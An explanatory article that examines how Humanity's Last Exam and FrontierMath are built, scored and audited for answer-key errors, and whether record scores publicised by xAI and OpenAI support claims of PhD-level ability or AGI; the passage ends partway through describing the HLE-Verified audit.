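# Do AI benchmarks such as Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath measure progress toward general intelligence?

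## What do Humanity's Last Exam and FrontierMath ask, and how are they scored?

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) and FrontierMath are sets of very hard questions for testing artificial intelligence. HLE has 2,500 public questions across academic subjects, and FrontierMath has 338 mathematics problems. Each is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI models with one another or this year's models with last year's. The models are mostly large language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on huge quantities of it. Most attention goes to the frontier models, the most capable ones at a given date.

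For some years the standard AI benchmark was Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a multiple-choice test across dozens of school and university subjects. By the time the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium published *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), their *Nature* paper on HLE, models were answering more than 90% of the questions on such a test correctly. A benchmark is saturated when the best models all score so high that their results no longer distinguish them. HLE and FrontierMath were designed with questions hard enough to leave plenty of room for scores to improve.

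Scores on both have climbed steeply since, and many people see this as a sign that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is near. AGI has no agreed definition, but here it means a system that can do, or learn to do, nearly all the intellectual work that people do. The two benchmarks are narrower. They consist of closed-ended questions, which have one known answer that a machine can check. How much we can infer from a right answer depends a good deal on how the organisers picked the questions.

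### How the organisers built Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, released HLE in January 2025. The systems-analysis.ru wiki article *Humanity's Last Exam (benchmark)* traces the idea to a conversation between Elon Musk and Dan Hendrycks, the Center's director. Musk thought MMLU's questions were at undergraduate level and wanted problems fit for a world-class expert. The public call for questions went out on 16 September 2024.

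Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Preview)* (2025) reports that nearly 1,000 people from more than 500 institutions in 50 countries contributed. Most were professors, researchers or holders of graduate degrees. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper.

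*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) reports that the organisers first tested each submitted question on several frontier models and let it through only if the models failed. Failing meant getting an exact-answer question wrong, or doing no better than random guessing on a multiple-choice one. Contributors logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions, fewer than one in five, stumped the models. "Hard" in HLE therefore primarily means hard for the models of late 2024, and this filtering has side effects on the scores.

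Scale AI then recruited reviewers with graduate degrees in the relevant field, who marked each question against a standard rubric and sent the writer comments on how to improve it. This first round produced a shortlist, from which the organisers and a group of expert reviewers chose the final set in a second round.

Phan and colleagues required submitted questions to be precise, unambiguous, solvable and impossible to answer with a quick search. They banned open-ended questions and those that depend on subjective judgment. The ban makes automatic marking possible but excludes much of what academics do. Contributors could not ask for a proof, a critique of a paper or the design of an experiment. They could include only the parts of such work that end in a short, agreed answer.

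The preview version had 2,700 public questions, and Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam (Text Only)* describes how the organisers reached the final 2,500 on 3 April 2025. They paid outsiders to find mistakes until 21 March and removed the errors that these people correctly flagged. They also looked for questions that could be answered with a web search by testing the same kind of model with and without search. If only the model with search got a question right, a person checked the question by hand and removed it if the answer was easy to find. Questions from a backup pool filled some of the gaps.

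The organisers keep a further, held-out set of questions private to check for contamination, which occurs when test questions or their answers appear in a model's training text or in its web searches during the test. Anyone can download the 2,500 public questions, so any developer's model may have been exposed to them. A model that does much better on the public questions than on the private ones has probably over-fitted to the public ones. Scale AI describes the private questions as equal in quality and difficulty to the public ones, but it published no scores on them with the preview version.

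### What the questions look like

Phan and colleagues classify 41% of HLE's questions as mathematics, 11% as biology or medicine, 10% as computer science or AI, 9% as physics, 9% as humanities or social sciences, 7% as chemistry, 4% as engineering and 9% as "other". An HLE score therefore depends heavily on mathematics. A model that solved every mathematics question and missed all the rest would get 41%. Among the published results below, no model reached that score without outside tools in the benchmark's first year.

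About 24% of the questions are multiple-choice. The others require a short exact answer, such as a number, a name or a formula. About 14% include a figure or diagram that the model must interpret. Because some models can only process text, a separate ranking covers the other 86%.

Questions in those formats vary widely. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) gives two examples. One asks who Jason's maternal great-grandfather was in Greek mythology. The other describes a block that slides without friction along a horizontal rail while attached to a rigid, massless rod, and asks how the forces relate during the motion. Someone who has read the right handbook can answer the first immediately, but the second requires a derivation.

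HLE's best-known sample question is more like the question about Jason than the one about the block. It asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small oval bone on each side of a hummingbird's tail. To follow the dense wording, a solver has to know that a sesamoid is a bone that sits inside a tendon, as the kneecap does, that an aponeurosis is a flat sheet of tendon, and that the *depressor caudae* is the muscle that pulls the tail down. The hard part is knowing the number, which general knowledge of bird anatomy is unlikely to supply. Somebody had to dissect the tail and count, and the solver has to have read that description or be able to find it. Phan and colleagues print the question without its answer, but the answer must be a small whole number, so a solver could guess it by luck.

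### How a model marks the answers, and what calibration error is

HLE grading is automated. The model being tested is prompted to give a final answer and its confidence in that answer as a percentage. A second model, OpenAI's o3-mini in the organisers' own setup, then picks the final answer out of the response and compares it with the answer key. Using a model as the judge allows for harmless variation, such as two ways of writing the same formula. However, Scale AI warns that different judge models and prompts can disagree on edge cases, such as how many decimal places are enough, and asks anyone who reports a score to state which judge they used.

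The headline figure is accuracy, the share of questions answered correctly. With this many questions, its margin of error is roughly one percentage point either way. In Scale AI's preview ranking, the top model scored 18.81%, plus or minus 1.47 points. Scale AI ranked one model above another only when their margins of error did not overlap. Scores near zero are even less informative about ability, because a model can earn points by guessing. If every multiple-choice question had five options, a model that guessed at all of them and missed everything else would score nearly 5%.

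The stated confidence feeds a second measure. If a model's percentages were trustworthy, it would be right on about 70% of the answers to which it gave 70% confidence. Calibration error is the distance from that ideal. The scoring program sorts the answers into bins by stated confidence. Within each bin it takes the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers, then squares the gaps, averages them with the fuller bins counting for more, and takes the square root:

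calibration error = √( Σ (n_b / N) × (accuracy_b − confidence_b)² )

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number of answers. Squaring the gaps gives large ones extra weight. Suppose a model's stated confidence is 90% on every question and 8% of its answers are correct. All its answers fall in one bin with a gap of 82 percentage points, so the calibration error is 82%.

Real models did about that badly at launch. Scale AI reported calibration errors above 80% and accuracies below 10%, which it took as strong evidence of confabulation, meaning that the models gave confident answers without the knowledge to support them. Calibration errors have since fallen but remain large. The encyclopedia entry *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces Scale AI's table of 1 May 2026, in which Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has an accuracy of 46.44% and a calibration error of 51%. A model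 would get roughly those figures if it claimed 97% confidence on every question and got 46% of them right. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had a slightly lower accuracy, 44.32%, but a smaller calibration error, 38%. It may well be the better model for someone who has to decide whether to rely on an answer, which the accuracy ranking doesn't show.

### FrontierMath's problems and tiers

FrontierMath comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development. Elliot Glazer and colleagues introduced it in November 2024. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026), expert mathematicians write and vet the problems, which cover most major branches of mathematics, from heavily computational number theory to abstract algebraic geometry. A typical problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch several hours, and the hardest take days.

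The problems come in four tiers of difficulty. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the first three as ranging from undergraduate problems to exploratory ones for an advanced graduate student. Tier 4, which Epoch AI added as an expansion set in July 2025, is research-level mathematics. Scores for Tiers 1–3 and for Tier 4 nearly always appear separately, so a "FrontierMath score" given without a tier can refer to either set.

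Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes the original version of FrontierMath, which had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 in Tier 4. On 12 June 2026, Epoch AI replaced it with a second version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 and removed 12, leaving 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4. Twelve problems are public as examples. Epoch AI keeps the rest private and uses them for scoring.

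OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to part of it. For the first version, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 of the 48 private problems in Tier 4 with their solutions. Epoch AI held out the rest, so it can compare an OpenAI model's results on the two parts.

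Bartosz Naskręcki, a mathematician at Adam Mickiewicz University in Poznań, told Research in Poland (2025) that for Tier 4 he had to invent a completely new problem with no existing solution. The answer had to be a very large number, so that a model could not hit on it by accident. One of the public problems, for example, had the answer 281718171540 before Epoch AI corrected a mistake in the problem's wording.

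### How a program checks a FrontierMath answer

A program checks FrontierMath answers, whereas HLE needs a judge model. The model being tested works on each problem in a harness, the software that supplies its tools, memory and task format. In Epoch AI's harness, the model can write out its reasoning and run Python code any number of times, with a limit of 30 seconds per run. It then submits a short Python function named answer() that takes no input and returns the result, usually a whole number or an exact algebraic expression. The checker runs the function, also with a 30-second limit. A correct result earns one point, and a wrong or missing result earns none.

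Epoch AI also limits a model to 1,000,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per problem, counting both what it reads and what it writes. At 660,000 tokens, the testing software forces the model to submit an answer. These limits matter when comparing scores over time, because Epoch AI raised the budget tenfold in November 2025 after noticing that models were running out of tokens more and more often. It then retested some strong recent models under the new limit.

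The prompt asks the model to explain its reasoning, but only the final answer is scored. A model therefore gets full credit for reaching the right integer on a hunch, and none for a sound argument that ends with an arithmetic slip.

### A public problem, step by step

The first sample problem that Epoch AI published builds on Artin's primitive root conjecture, an open question in number theory. The conjecture predicts the proportion of primes for which a given number is a primitive root. If you start with 1 and keep multiplying by 2, the remainders after division by the prime 7 are 2, 4, 1. It takes three steps to reach 1, so 2 has order 3 modulo 7. Multiplying by 3 instead gives 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1, so 3 has order 6. That is the highest order possible for 7, since there are only six non-zero remainders, and a number with the highest possible order is called a primitive root. For the prime 11,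 the number 2 is a primitive root, with order 10, but 3 has order only 5.

The sample problem is, roughly, to find the share of primes for which the order of 2 modulo the prime is larger than the order of 3. For example, 11 counts towards that share but 7 does not. The full problem uses a truncated form of the order and then takes a limit. The answer is the share to six decimal places, written as a whole number.

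Requiring six decimal places rules out the obvious shortcut. A model with Python can check a few million primes and get the first two or three digits. If the primes behave like random draws, getting the sixth digit this way would take roughly a hundred billion of them, far more than 30-second runs allow. So the solver has to work out how the two orders vary together from prime to prime, turn this into an exact formula for the share, and only then have the computer evaluate it. Most of that is theory, and a specialist would know where to begin, though a good student might well not.

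In a discussion on the forum LessWrong, *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a critic pointed out that a formula in the problem's statement made no sense as printed. The problem's author agreed, and Epoch AI's version now has the correct formula.

The hummingbird question and the Artin problem both have a single number as their answer, but the first answer can be found in the anatomical literature, while the second has to be derived. The average HLE question lies somewhere between the two, since so much of HLE is mathematics. HLE's mix of recall and derivation is a reason not to treat the two benchmarks as harder and easier versions of the same test.

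### The scores from launch to late 2026

When HLE appeared, the best of the models that Live Science lists, OpenAI's o1, scored 8.3%. The organisers thought it plausible that models would pass 50% by the end of 2025. On 12 February 2026, the record without tools was 48.4%, held by Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. Live Science puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields. That is a useful ceiling, but nobody is an expert in every subject on the exam, and a single person sitting all of it would presumably do very badly.

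Scores also depend on whether a model can use tools. In early 2025, according to the systems-analysis.ru article, OpenAI's Deep Research, which could search the web, scored 26.6%, while the best model without tools scored below 20%. Scale AI's official ranking leaves out scores achieved with tools, so the video-conferencing company Zoom keeps its own list, the *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools*, on which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had 64.7% in April 2026. Zoom complains that other lists mix scores on the full exam with scores on the text-only part, so people who ask for the current record tend to get a wrong answer.

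Scores on FrontierMath started even lower. No model solved 2% of it at launch, according to the blog downes.ca, which names six models, including o1-preview, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro held the Tier 4 record in October 2025 with 13%, or six of 48 problems, one more than Gemini 2.5 Deep Think. Epoch AI ran GPT-5 Pro twice, once in the ordinary web app with search and code, and once in its own harness. Each run solved six problems, and together they solved eight, or 17%. The 17% is a pass@k score, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, with k equal to 2. Headlines do not always make clear whether a score is for one attempt or several.

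Epoch AI considers web search legitimate on FrontierMath because the problems are unpublished and looking up papers is part of doing mathematics. Web search is more of a concern on HLE because its questions are on the open internet.

According to the company blog Digital Applied (2026), Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored roughly 88% on Tier 4 of FrontierMath's second version in June 2026, and about 87% on Tiers 1–3, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro. The best Tier 4 scores have since risen to nearly 100%.

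The table lists the leading scores by date. A dagger marks a score that is not directly comparable with those next to it because the questions or tools were different.

| Date | Test and version | Model | Score | Tools | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jan 2025 | HLE, launch version | o1 | 8.3% | none | Live Science |
| Feb 2025 | HLE, early version | Deep Research | 26.6% † | web search | systems-analysis.ru |
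| Spring 2025 | HLE, preview | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18.8% | none | systems-analysis.ru |
| Jul 2025 | HLE, 2,500 questions | Grok 4 | about 25% | none | systems-analysis.ru |
| Feb 2026 | HLE, 2,500 questions | Gemini 3 Deep Think | 48.4% | none | Live Science |
| Apr 2026 | HLE, 2,500 questions | Claude Mythos Preview | 64.7% † | yes | Zoom |
| Nov 2026 | HLE-Diamond, 1,000 questions | Claude Fable 5.2 | 80.2% † | not stated | secondary list |
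| Nov 2024 | FrontierMath, launch set | six models | under 2% † | Python | downes.ca |
| Oct 2025 | FrontierMath Tier 4, v1 | GPT-5 Pro | 13% | Python, and web search in one run | Epoch AI |
| Nov 2025 | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, v1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 38% | Python | Epoch AI |
| Nov 2025 | FrontierMath Tier 4, v1 | Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | Python | Epoch AI |
| Early 2026 | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, v1 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 50% | Python | Epoch AI |
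| Early 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4, v1 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38% | Python | Epoch AI |
| Jun 2026 | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, v2 | Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 Pro | about 87% † | Python | Digital Applied |
| Jun 2026 | FrontierMath Tier 4, v2 | Claude Fable 5 | about 88% † | Python | Digital Applied |

The jump in the table from 38% to 88% on Tier 4 within a few months reflects both a better model and a corrected test. Digital Applied reports that all models scored higher on the second version while their order stayed about the same, as one would expect if the old answer key had been marking right answers wrong. We would need the same model's score on both versions to tell how much each change contributed.

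The table also omits the figures that OpenAI published for its own models o3 and o3-mini, because Epoch AI did not run those tests. Epoch AI suggests that its results may differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI used a more powerful harness or more computing time, or because OpenAI's tests covered an earlier set of 180 problems and Epoch AI's covered 290. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* also describes a separate project with the same name, made up of problems that no mathematician has solved yet. Its results do not count towards any of the four tiers.

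### HLE-Diamond and the newer versions of the exam

HLE has split into several tests too. The Center for AI Safety maintains a version called HLE-Rolling, which it updates as people report mistakes. Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* explains that the organisers also replaced some easy questions with harder ones from the held-out set in the 17 September 2026 edition. They intend researchers to switch to HLE-Rolling once frontier models reach the original's "noise ceiling", the score above which errors in the answer key leave no room to improve.

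Five days later, on 22 September, the Center and Scale AI introduced HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology of the model-ranking company Artificial Analysis, already includes HLE-Diamond in the current index and lists the original HLE as a legacy test. By November 2026 the highest accuracy on the subset was 80.2%, from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, followed by OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 72.2% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon at 71.3%. Alibaba's Qwen4-Max was next at 44.9%, and the lowest score listed was 8.8%. The subset therefore still separates models well, including those at the top.

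The difference between February's 48.4% and the 80.2% doesn't measure progress, because the organisers picked the 1,000 questions from a larger pool, and a subset can be easier or harder than the whole. A fair comparison would need one model's score on both the subset and the full pool.

### What a high score would show, according to HLE's authors

When the best models were still getting nine questions in ten wrong, Phan and colleagues wrote that a high score on their exam would show that a model knows the latest science and can answer questions with one checkable answer as well as an expert. They added that such a score "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities" or artificial general intelligence, because the exam tests structured academic problems and research is mostly open-ended. Scale AI put the same caution on its public results page, directly above the ranking.

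## How are the scores presented as signs of general intelligence?

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, quoted the HLE paper when it launched its Grok 4 model on 9 July 2025, but it left out the authors' warning about AGI. In the launch post, xAI's *Grok 4* (2025), the company picked another line from the paper, which describes HLE as "designed to be the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". The authors presumably meant that nobody should need another exam of this type. Next to a record score, though, the phrase can easily sound as if the model has passed the last test there is.

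### Grok 4 and "PhD level"

xAI began the post by calling Grok 4 "the most intelligent model in the world". After a short account of the training, it put HLE ahead of every other test. Musk went further in that evening's livestream. According to PinkNews' *Elon Musk unveils Grok 4 in the wake of Nazi controversy* (2025), he said Grok 4 was "better than PhD level in every subject, no exceptions". He limited this to academic questions, and he admitted that the model might sometimes lack common sense and had not yet discovered new physics, "but that is just a matter of time". BGR's *Musk Unveils 'PhD-Level' Grok 4 AI Following Nazi Chatbot Uproar* quotes his timetable. He expected Grok to discover useful new technologies by the end of 2026 at the latest, and thought it might discover new physics that year too.

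None of these remarks mentions AGI. Musk explicitly claimed that Grok 4 beat people with doctorates on academic questions and that discoveries would follow. The HLE results served as the evidence. He and his team showed them in the same livestream, and The Decoder's *Musk unveils Grok 4 as xAI's new AI model* treated them as support for his comparison with graduate students.

The results were much more modest than the claims. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'* reports a score of 25.4% for Grok 4 without tools. Engadget reports around 40% for the same model, presumably with tools, and over 50% for Grok 4 Heavy, a version that runs several agents on a question at once. A model that gets three in four questions wrong might still beat most PhDs on them, but confirming this would require the PhDs' scores. xAI's post includes a human result for Vending-Bench, which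 simulates running a vending business, but none for HLE.

xAI's statement that Grok 4 Heavy was the first model to score 50% on HLE was based on the text-only subset, which is about 86% of the exam. The post says this further down, in brackets, where it gives the score as 50.7%. To reach 50% on the whole exam, Grok 4 Heavy would also have needed to get about 46% of the questions with images right.

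The next day, Musk made an even bolder claim in an X post reproduced by ForkLog, writing that Grok 4 "essentially never gets math/physics exam questions wrong, unless they are skillfully adversarial". Mathematics and physics make up half of HLE. Even if all of Grok 4's correct answers without tools had been in those two subjects, it would have missed about half of their questions. The claim is therefore consistent with Grok 4's HLE score only if HLE's questions count as "skillfully adversarial". They do, since the organisers kept only questions that earlier models had got wrong, but then HLE can hardly be evidence for the claim.

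### GPT-6 Astra and the "AGI era"

OpenAI reported much higher scores when it launched GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. Its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, calls the model the "world's most intelligent and aligned", where "aligned" roughly means that it does what people intend. The first score in the post is for FrontierMath. OpenAI wrote that Astra "saturates FrontierMath Tier 4" with 98% (97.6% in the full table), and added in the same sentence that the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems in mathematics. HLE appears only in a table near the end. Each company led with a test on which its model had set a record.

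Further down, a section on scientific discovery opens with a quotation from Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, the institute that runs FrontierMath: "The story is: end of one era, start of another." OpenAI quoted the line without context, so it is unclear which eras Burnham meant. He may well have been talking about mathematics benchmarks, but a reader who had seen that day's headlines would probably have assumed he meant a bigger change.

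Those headlines came from a press briefing by Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who was speaking for himself. OpenAI made no formal claim of AGI in its launch materials, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Fried, 2026) quotes Brockman as saying of AGI's arrival, "I think it might be about this model", and ending the briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era." *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (Constantin, 2026) reports that he left it to readers to decide whether Astra qualifies, then added, "I think we're there."

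Brockman based his case mainly on what the model does outside exams. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reports that he connected the AGI era with computer use, the model's ability to operate ordinary software as a person would. In a longer quotation in Formosa Deportiva's *OpenAI hails new era of artificial general intelligence with Astra model release*, he points to models that are "solving unsolved 100-year-old math problems" and that people can also use to speed up the economy. He cites no FrontierMath or HLE score in either remark, so showing that the two benchmarks are poor evidence of AGI would not answer his case.

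OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was less keen on the term AGI. Days before the launch, he said on a podcast that it was "at best" a very poorly defined term, and that he had been about to call it "an irrelevant marketing term". The launch coverage supports his point about the definition, since its versions differ from each other and from OpenAI's own. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Forlini defines it as a system that does all such work at least as well as people, and Constantin as systems that are generally smarter than humans. A near-perfect mathematics score has some bearing on whether a system is smarter than humans, but very little on whether it outperforms them at "most economically valuable work", because most of that work involves no research mathematics.

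### What the press added

Some reports attributed Brockman's opinion to OpenAI. Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, wrote that OpenAI "says" the model likely marks the onset of AGI, though he also noted that the line came from Brockman's briefing. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* linked AGI to exam scores that OpenAI had put close to a claim about intelligence. Under the question of why everyone was talking about AGI, it followed a line about progress towards "high-level intelligence" with Astra's 98% on FrontierMath and its results on two other tests.

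The clearest mismatch between a headline and its article came earlier, in February 2026, when Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had just reached 48.4% on HLE. The Live Science headline said that acing the exam "might point to the first signs of AGI". The record was still below 50%, and the line directly below the headline said that experts denied that the score showed AGI had arrived. The article also overstated the caveat in the HLE paper. It said HLE's creators had stated that a high score is "in no way indicative" of AGI, but their paper says only that a high score would not suggest AGI by itself, so it could still count as part of a larger case.

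Manuel Schottdorf, a University of Delaware neuroscientist who wrote one of the questions, also told Live Science that doing well on HLE is "a necessary, but not a sufficient criterion" for true intelligence. It is common to caution that a high score is not sufficient. The claim that it is necessary is harder to accept, because people are the standard example of general intelligence and no person could do well on the whole exam. A system could presumably learn almost any job a person can do without knowing how many tendons a hummingbird has in its tail.

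By the time of the Astra launch, the press was checking the claims more carefully. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* set Brockman's remarks against the views of outside evaluators. The ARC Prize Foundation, whose ARC-AGI-3 test uses unfamiliar game-like puzzles, praised Astra's result but said it was "not claiming that it is AGI". The makers of ARC-AGI-3 and HLE were therefore both more cautious about what high scores meant than the companies that advertised them.

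### Do human experts really score 90%?

A score means more to most readers if they know what a person would get. The usual figure for HLE is that experts score around 90% in their own fields, which Live Science reports without a source. *ReThinker* (2026), a research paper on scientific reasoning by models, compares human experts, with an "average accuracy >90%", to Grok 4, at about 25.4%, but cites no source for the human figure in that sentence.

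There is no sign that anyone measured an overall human score on Humanity's Last Exam. Phan and colleagues wrote of a gap between the models and the expert human frontier, but that frontier is the answer key, not a test result, and it combines what all the contributors knew. IntuitionLabs, a company blog and so a weak source, also reads the *Nature* version of the study as identifying a gap without directly measuring an overall human score. Scale AI asked its reviewers to rate the questions rather than take the exam, so the review did not produce a human score either.

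The figure for human experts may come from models' scores on older tests. Phan and colleagues say that models now score over 90% on tests such as MMLU, and *ReThinker* repeats this a few lines before giving its human figure. Someone summarising the paper could easily have attributed the 90% to experts on the new test by mistake. This is a guess, but the figure shouldn't be used as a human baseline or as a ceiling for models until someone publishes a measurement of expert performance.

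To measure properly how well experts score in their own field, the researchers would have to find experts who had never seen the questions, and decide how long they get, whether they may look things up, and how wide a field is. On the hummingbird question, an anatomist who has dissected hummingbird tails would do very well, an ornithologist might not, and a molecular biologist would be guessing. The 90% figure is almost true by definition if "own field" means the question writer's narrow specialty, but it seems far too high if it means all of biology.

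The choice also determines who scores higher in the comparison with Grok 4. A physicist who answered 90% of the physics questions correctly and no others would score about 8% overall, because physics is 9% of the exam. That is far below Grok 4's 25.4%, but a model that got 25% on the physics questions alone would be far behind the physicist. PinkNews also quotes Musk as saying that Grok 4 was smarter than almost all graduate students "in all disciplines, simultaneously". The total score gives that claim some support, because no student has studied everything, but it doesn't support "better than PhD level in every subject", which would take a separate comparison with specialists in each one.

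### Why developers quote exam scores

Developers have decent reasons to quote these tests. A program can mark a FrontierMath answer in seconds, and a judge model can mark all of HLE without human experts. Scores for models from rival companies can be compared if the settings match. When the answer is a twelve-digit integer, there is little room to dispute whether the model got it right. Phan and colleagues also created HLE because the older exams were saturated and harder questions were needed.

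The other evidence in launch posts tends to be worse than benchmark scores. OpenAI's post includes a testimonial from Niko Grupen of Harvey, a legal AI company, who said that Astra approached legal work "the way a discerning lawyer does". He may be right, but readers can't check his claim or compare it with what he might have said about a competitor. The post also reports results on OpenAI's internal tests, which outsiders can't run. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath too, but Epoch AI runs its own tests of the models on it. Published scores can also be unflattering to the company. OpenAI's table shows Astra behind three of Anthropic's Claude models on HLE, which no testimonial would have mentioned.

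All of this supports quoting the score, but it doesn't show what the score means. When a score is hard to dispute, the claim printed beside it can seem equally well supported.

### The argument in four steps

Neither Musk nor OpenAI set out in full how a score on either benchmark would show general intelligence. Reconstructed from what they said and from how they arranged it, the argument runs like this:

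1. The score is accurate. The model really did get that share of the questions right.
2. A right answer shows the ability being tested, such as expert knowledge or mathematical reasoning. The model didn't guess, or remember the answer from its training.
3. That ability is general. A model that has it will also be good at intellectual tasks that look nothing like the exam.
4. The ability carries over to real work and discovery, where nobody has prepared a question with a known answer.

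People who quote a score usually assume it is accurate. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a project to check and correct HLE's questions, points out that comparing models by a single accuracy figure assumes that errors in the questions and answers are few and evenly spread. If most of the wrong answers in the key were in chemistry, for example, the model best at chemistry would lose the most points, and the ranking could be wrong.

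People routinely treat a person's exam score as evidence of wider ability. Kai Riemer and Sandra Peter, in the University of Sydney's *AI is failing 'Humanity's Last Exam'* (2026), use the example of the bar exam. Someone who passes it will probably make a competent lawyer, because the understanding needed for the exam is also useful in the job. They argue that a model's pass shows only that it can produce correct-looking answers to legal questions, not that it can counsel a nervous client or use judgment when a situation is ambiguous. They are right that we can't assume exam success means the same thing for a machine as for a person. But they also say that for AI the test measures "only performance on the test itself", and the bar exam example doesn't establish that. Researchers can measure whether models that do better on exams also do better at legal work.

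Musk's forecast depends on all four steps. When he says "matter of time," he is predicting that the ability will carry over to discovery, and HLE scores give little support to that prediction if the model earned them by recalling obscure facts. Someone who is 80% sure of each step, and who treats the steps as independent, should be only about 41% sure of the conclusion. The steps probably aren't independent, because a model that reasons its way to the answers is also more likely to reason well elsewhere, so the right figure could be much higher.

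More modest conclusions need fewer assumptions. If the scores are accurate and the right answers come from real mathematical reasoning, the rise on FrontierMath shows that models have become much better at hard mathematics problems with checkable answers. That would be a remarkable change in two years, even if it were no evidence of whether a model could run a laboratory or practise law.

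## How accurate are the scores themselves?

A score can only be as accurate as the answer key, and HLE's reviewers spent little time checking it. Phan and colleagues told them they could skip checking a solution if it would take more than five minutes, and estimated that an entire review would take three to five minutes. A reviewer may be able to spot a vague question in that time, but not check a derivation that took a specialist an afternoon.

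### Audits of Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a research non-profit that builds AI tools for scientists, compared HLE's answers with the published literature. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) describes how FutureHouse ran its literature-searching agent, Crow, on all 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions and brought in independent experts. Peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted around 30% of the official answers and supported around 50%. The verdict on the other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set called HLE Bio/Chem Gold.

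Thirty percent of 321 questions is about 96, or less than 4% of the whole exam. The result casts doubt on HLE biology scores, but we can't use it to estimate how many of the mathematics answers are wrong.

The HLE organisers then reviewed a subset of biology, chemistry and health questions themselves, and partly replicated the finding. Several experts checked each question, and the question's author could answer their objections. Phan and colleagues report that the experts still disagreed with about 18% of the answers after this process. When the organisers counted every question to which any expert objected, the figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's. Much of the dispute is therefore about how many experts must object before an answer counts as wrong.

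There are arguments for both counts. In several cases, only one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the matter, so a lone objection can easily be mistaken. Some answers also come from a contributor's own experiments, which a literature search may not be able to confirm. On the other hand, contributors had prize money and co-authorship at stake when they defended their questions. If an answer rests only on one laboratory's unpublished result, even a model trained on everything in print may have to guess.

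For the exam as a whole, the organisers audited a sample of 200 questions, removed or revised questions with similar faults, and then audited 200 more. They estimated the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%. A sample of 200 gives a margin of error of about five percentage points.

### Why a filter for hard questions lets wrong answers through

HLE accepted only questions that the models of 2024 answered incorrectly. Questions with a wrong answer in the key almost always passed this filter, because a model that solved one correctly would not match the key.

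About 13,000 of the roughly 70,000 attempted submissions (19%) passed the model filter. If 5% of all attempts (3,500) had a wrong answer key and every one of them passed, they would make up 27% of the questions that reached the expert reviewers. The filter would have raised the error rate more than fivefold, because it would have passed all the questions with wrong keys but only 14% of the sound ones (9,500 of 66,500).

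The 5% starting error rate is illustrative. Nobody has published the real rate, so the closeness of 27% to the auditors' figures proves nothing. But the effect doesn't depend on the exact rate, and it gets worse as models improve. If the models had failed only 5% of the sound questions, the same 3,500 flawed questions would have made up just over half of what was left. A harder successor built by the same method will need far more checking than HLE had.

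The filter also lowered the first scores. Phan and colleagues call the low results at launch "partially by design". The scores were above zero because models are inconsistent. A question that a model answers correctly three times in ten still has a 70% chance of getting past that model, which may then answer it correctly when tested.

This filtering affects comparisons between the early models. OpenAI's o1 was one of the models used to filter the questions, but o3-mini was not. On the text-only questions, o1 scored 7.8% and o3-mini 13.4%. Some of that gap may exist because the organisers had removed the questions o1 could answer. Being left out of the filter can't give every model a large advantage, though, because DeepSeek-R1 was also left out and scored only 8.5%. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes in scores near zero are weak evidence of progress.

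### What happened to the scores after correction

The most thorough audit, *HLE-Verified*, came in February 2026 from a team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company that makes the Qwen models. The team reviewed all 2,500 questions, judging the question, the answer and the written solution separately. Outside experts gave a first opinion, several frontier models attempted each question eight times, and internal experts made the decision. They passed 668 questions unchanged. Two expert teams independently proposed corrections to the questions that looked repairable, and a final group chose between them, producing 1,143 revised questions. The team labelled the remaining 689 "uncertain" because it couldn't settle whether they were valid.

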